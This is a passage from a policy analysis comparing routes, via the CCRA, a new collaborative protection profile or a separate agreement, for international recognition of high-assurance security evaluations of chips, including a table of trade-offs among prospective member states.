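The CCRA's preamble permits members to make separate recognition agreements with one another, and Article 3 does not govern those agreements. A small group of members could therefore agree to recognise level 5 evaluations of security blocks, even where a chip or the record of its location involves classified information. They would still have to obey their own laws, so a US statute requiring an American laboratory would override the agreement, as it would the CCRA.

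The group could write a narrower right of refusal. For example, a state could suspend a certificate for 60 days if it gave the certifier a technical reason and allowed a second laboratory to repeat the disputed test. To extend the suspension, it would have to show that the test had failed. Some reasons would be secret, and no clause can force a government to trust a chip, but a vendor would at least know how a dispute would proceed and how long it might last.

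Japan would be the easiest partner for the United States because it can negotiate for itself. The Netherlands has more European experience, but it can't on its own recognize a foreign certificate under the EU scheme. The Dutch government could perhaps accept a Japanese evaluation for export-control purposes alone, since national security remains the responsibility of member states. The EU might object, and the question would take time to resolve.

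Malaysia could join to accept certificates and host timing servers, without issuing certificates itself. In return, it might ask for easier access to American chips. Taiwan could take part under a name the other members accept, as it does in the Asia-Pacific agreement on telecommunications equipment. Its participation would give auditors regular access to the factories and Taiwanese officials a say in the rules.

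#### How the routes compare

The time estimates for new arrangements are rough. Those for the profile are based on earlier groups' records. The estimate for a separate agreement is a guess that assumes the members adopt European methods for rating attacks on smart cards.

| | CCRA as it stands | New collaborative profile | Separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Available now | Three to four years, then an evaluation | One to two years, then an evaluation |
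| Depth | EAL2, basic attacker | Up to EAL4, enhanced-basic attacker | As deep as members agree, including level 5 |
| Membership | 36 states, without Taiwan | The same 36 | A few states, possibly with Taiwan |
| Exposure to refusal | High, since states can demand more than EAL2 | Moderate, because Article 3 still applies | Lowest, if members agree on a narrow clause |

A separate agreement is the best of the three options for a check that has to resist the chip's owner, because only it can offer recognition at the necessary depth. However, it may have few members. If the United States and Japan recognised each other's evaluations and nobody else joined, the Dutch owner's government would still need some other basis for accepting the chip in Malaysia. The company could reduce that risk by asking one laboratory for both an ordinary CCRA certificate at EAL2, for the many states that need only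 basic assurance, and a level 5 analysis of the same security block, for the few that have agreed to rely on it.
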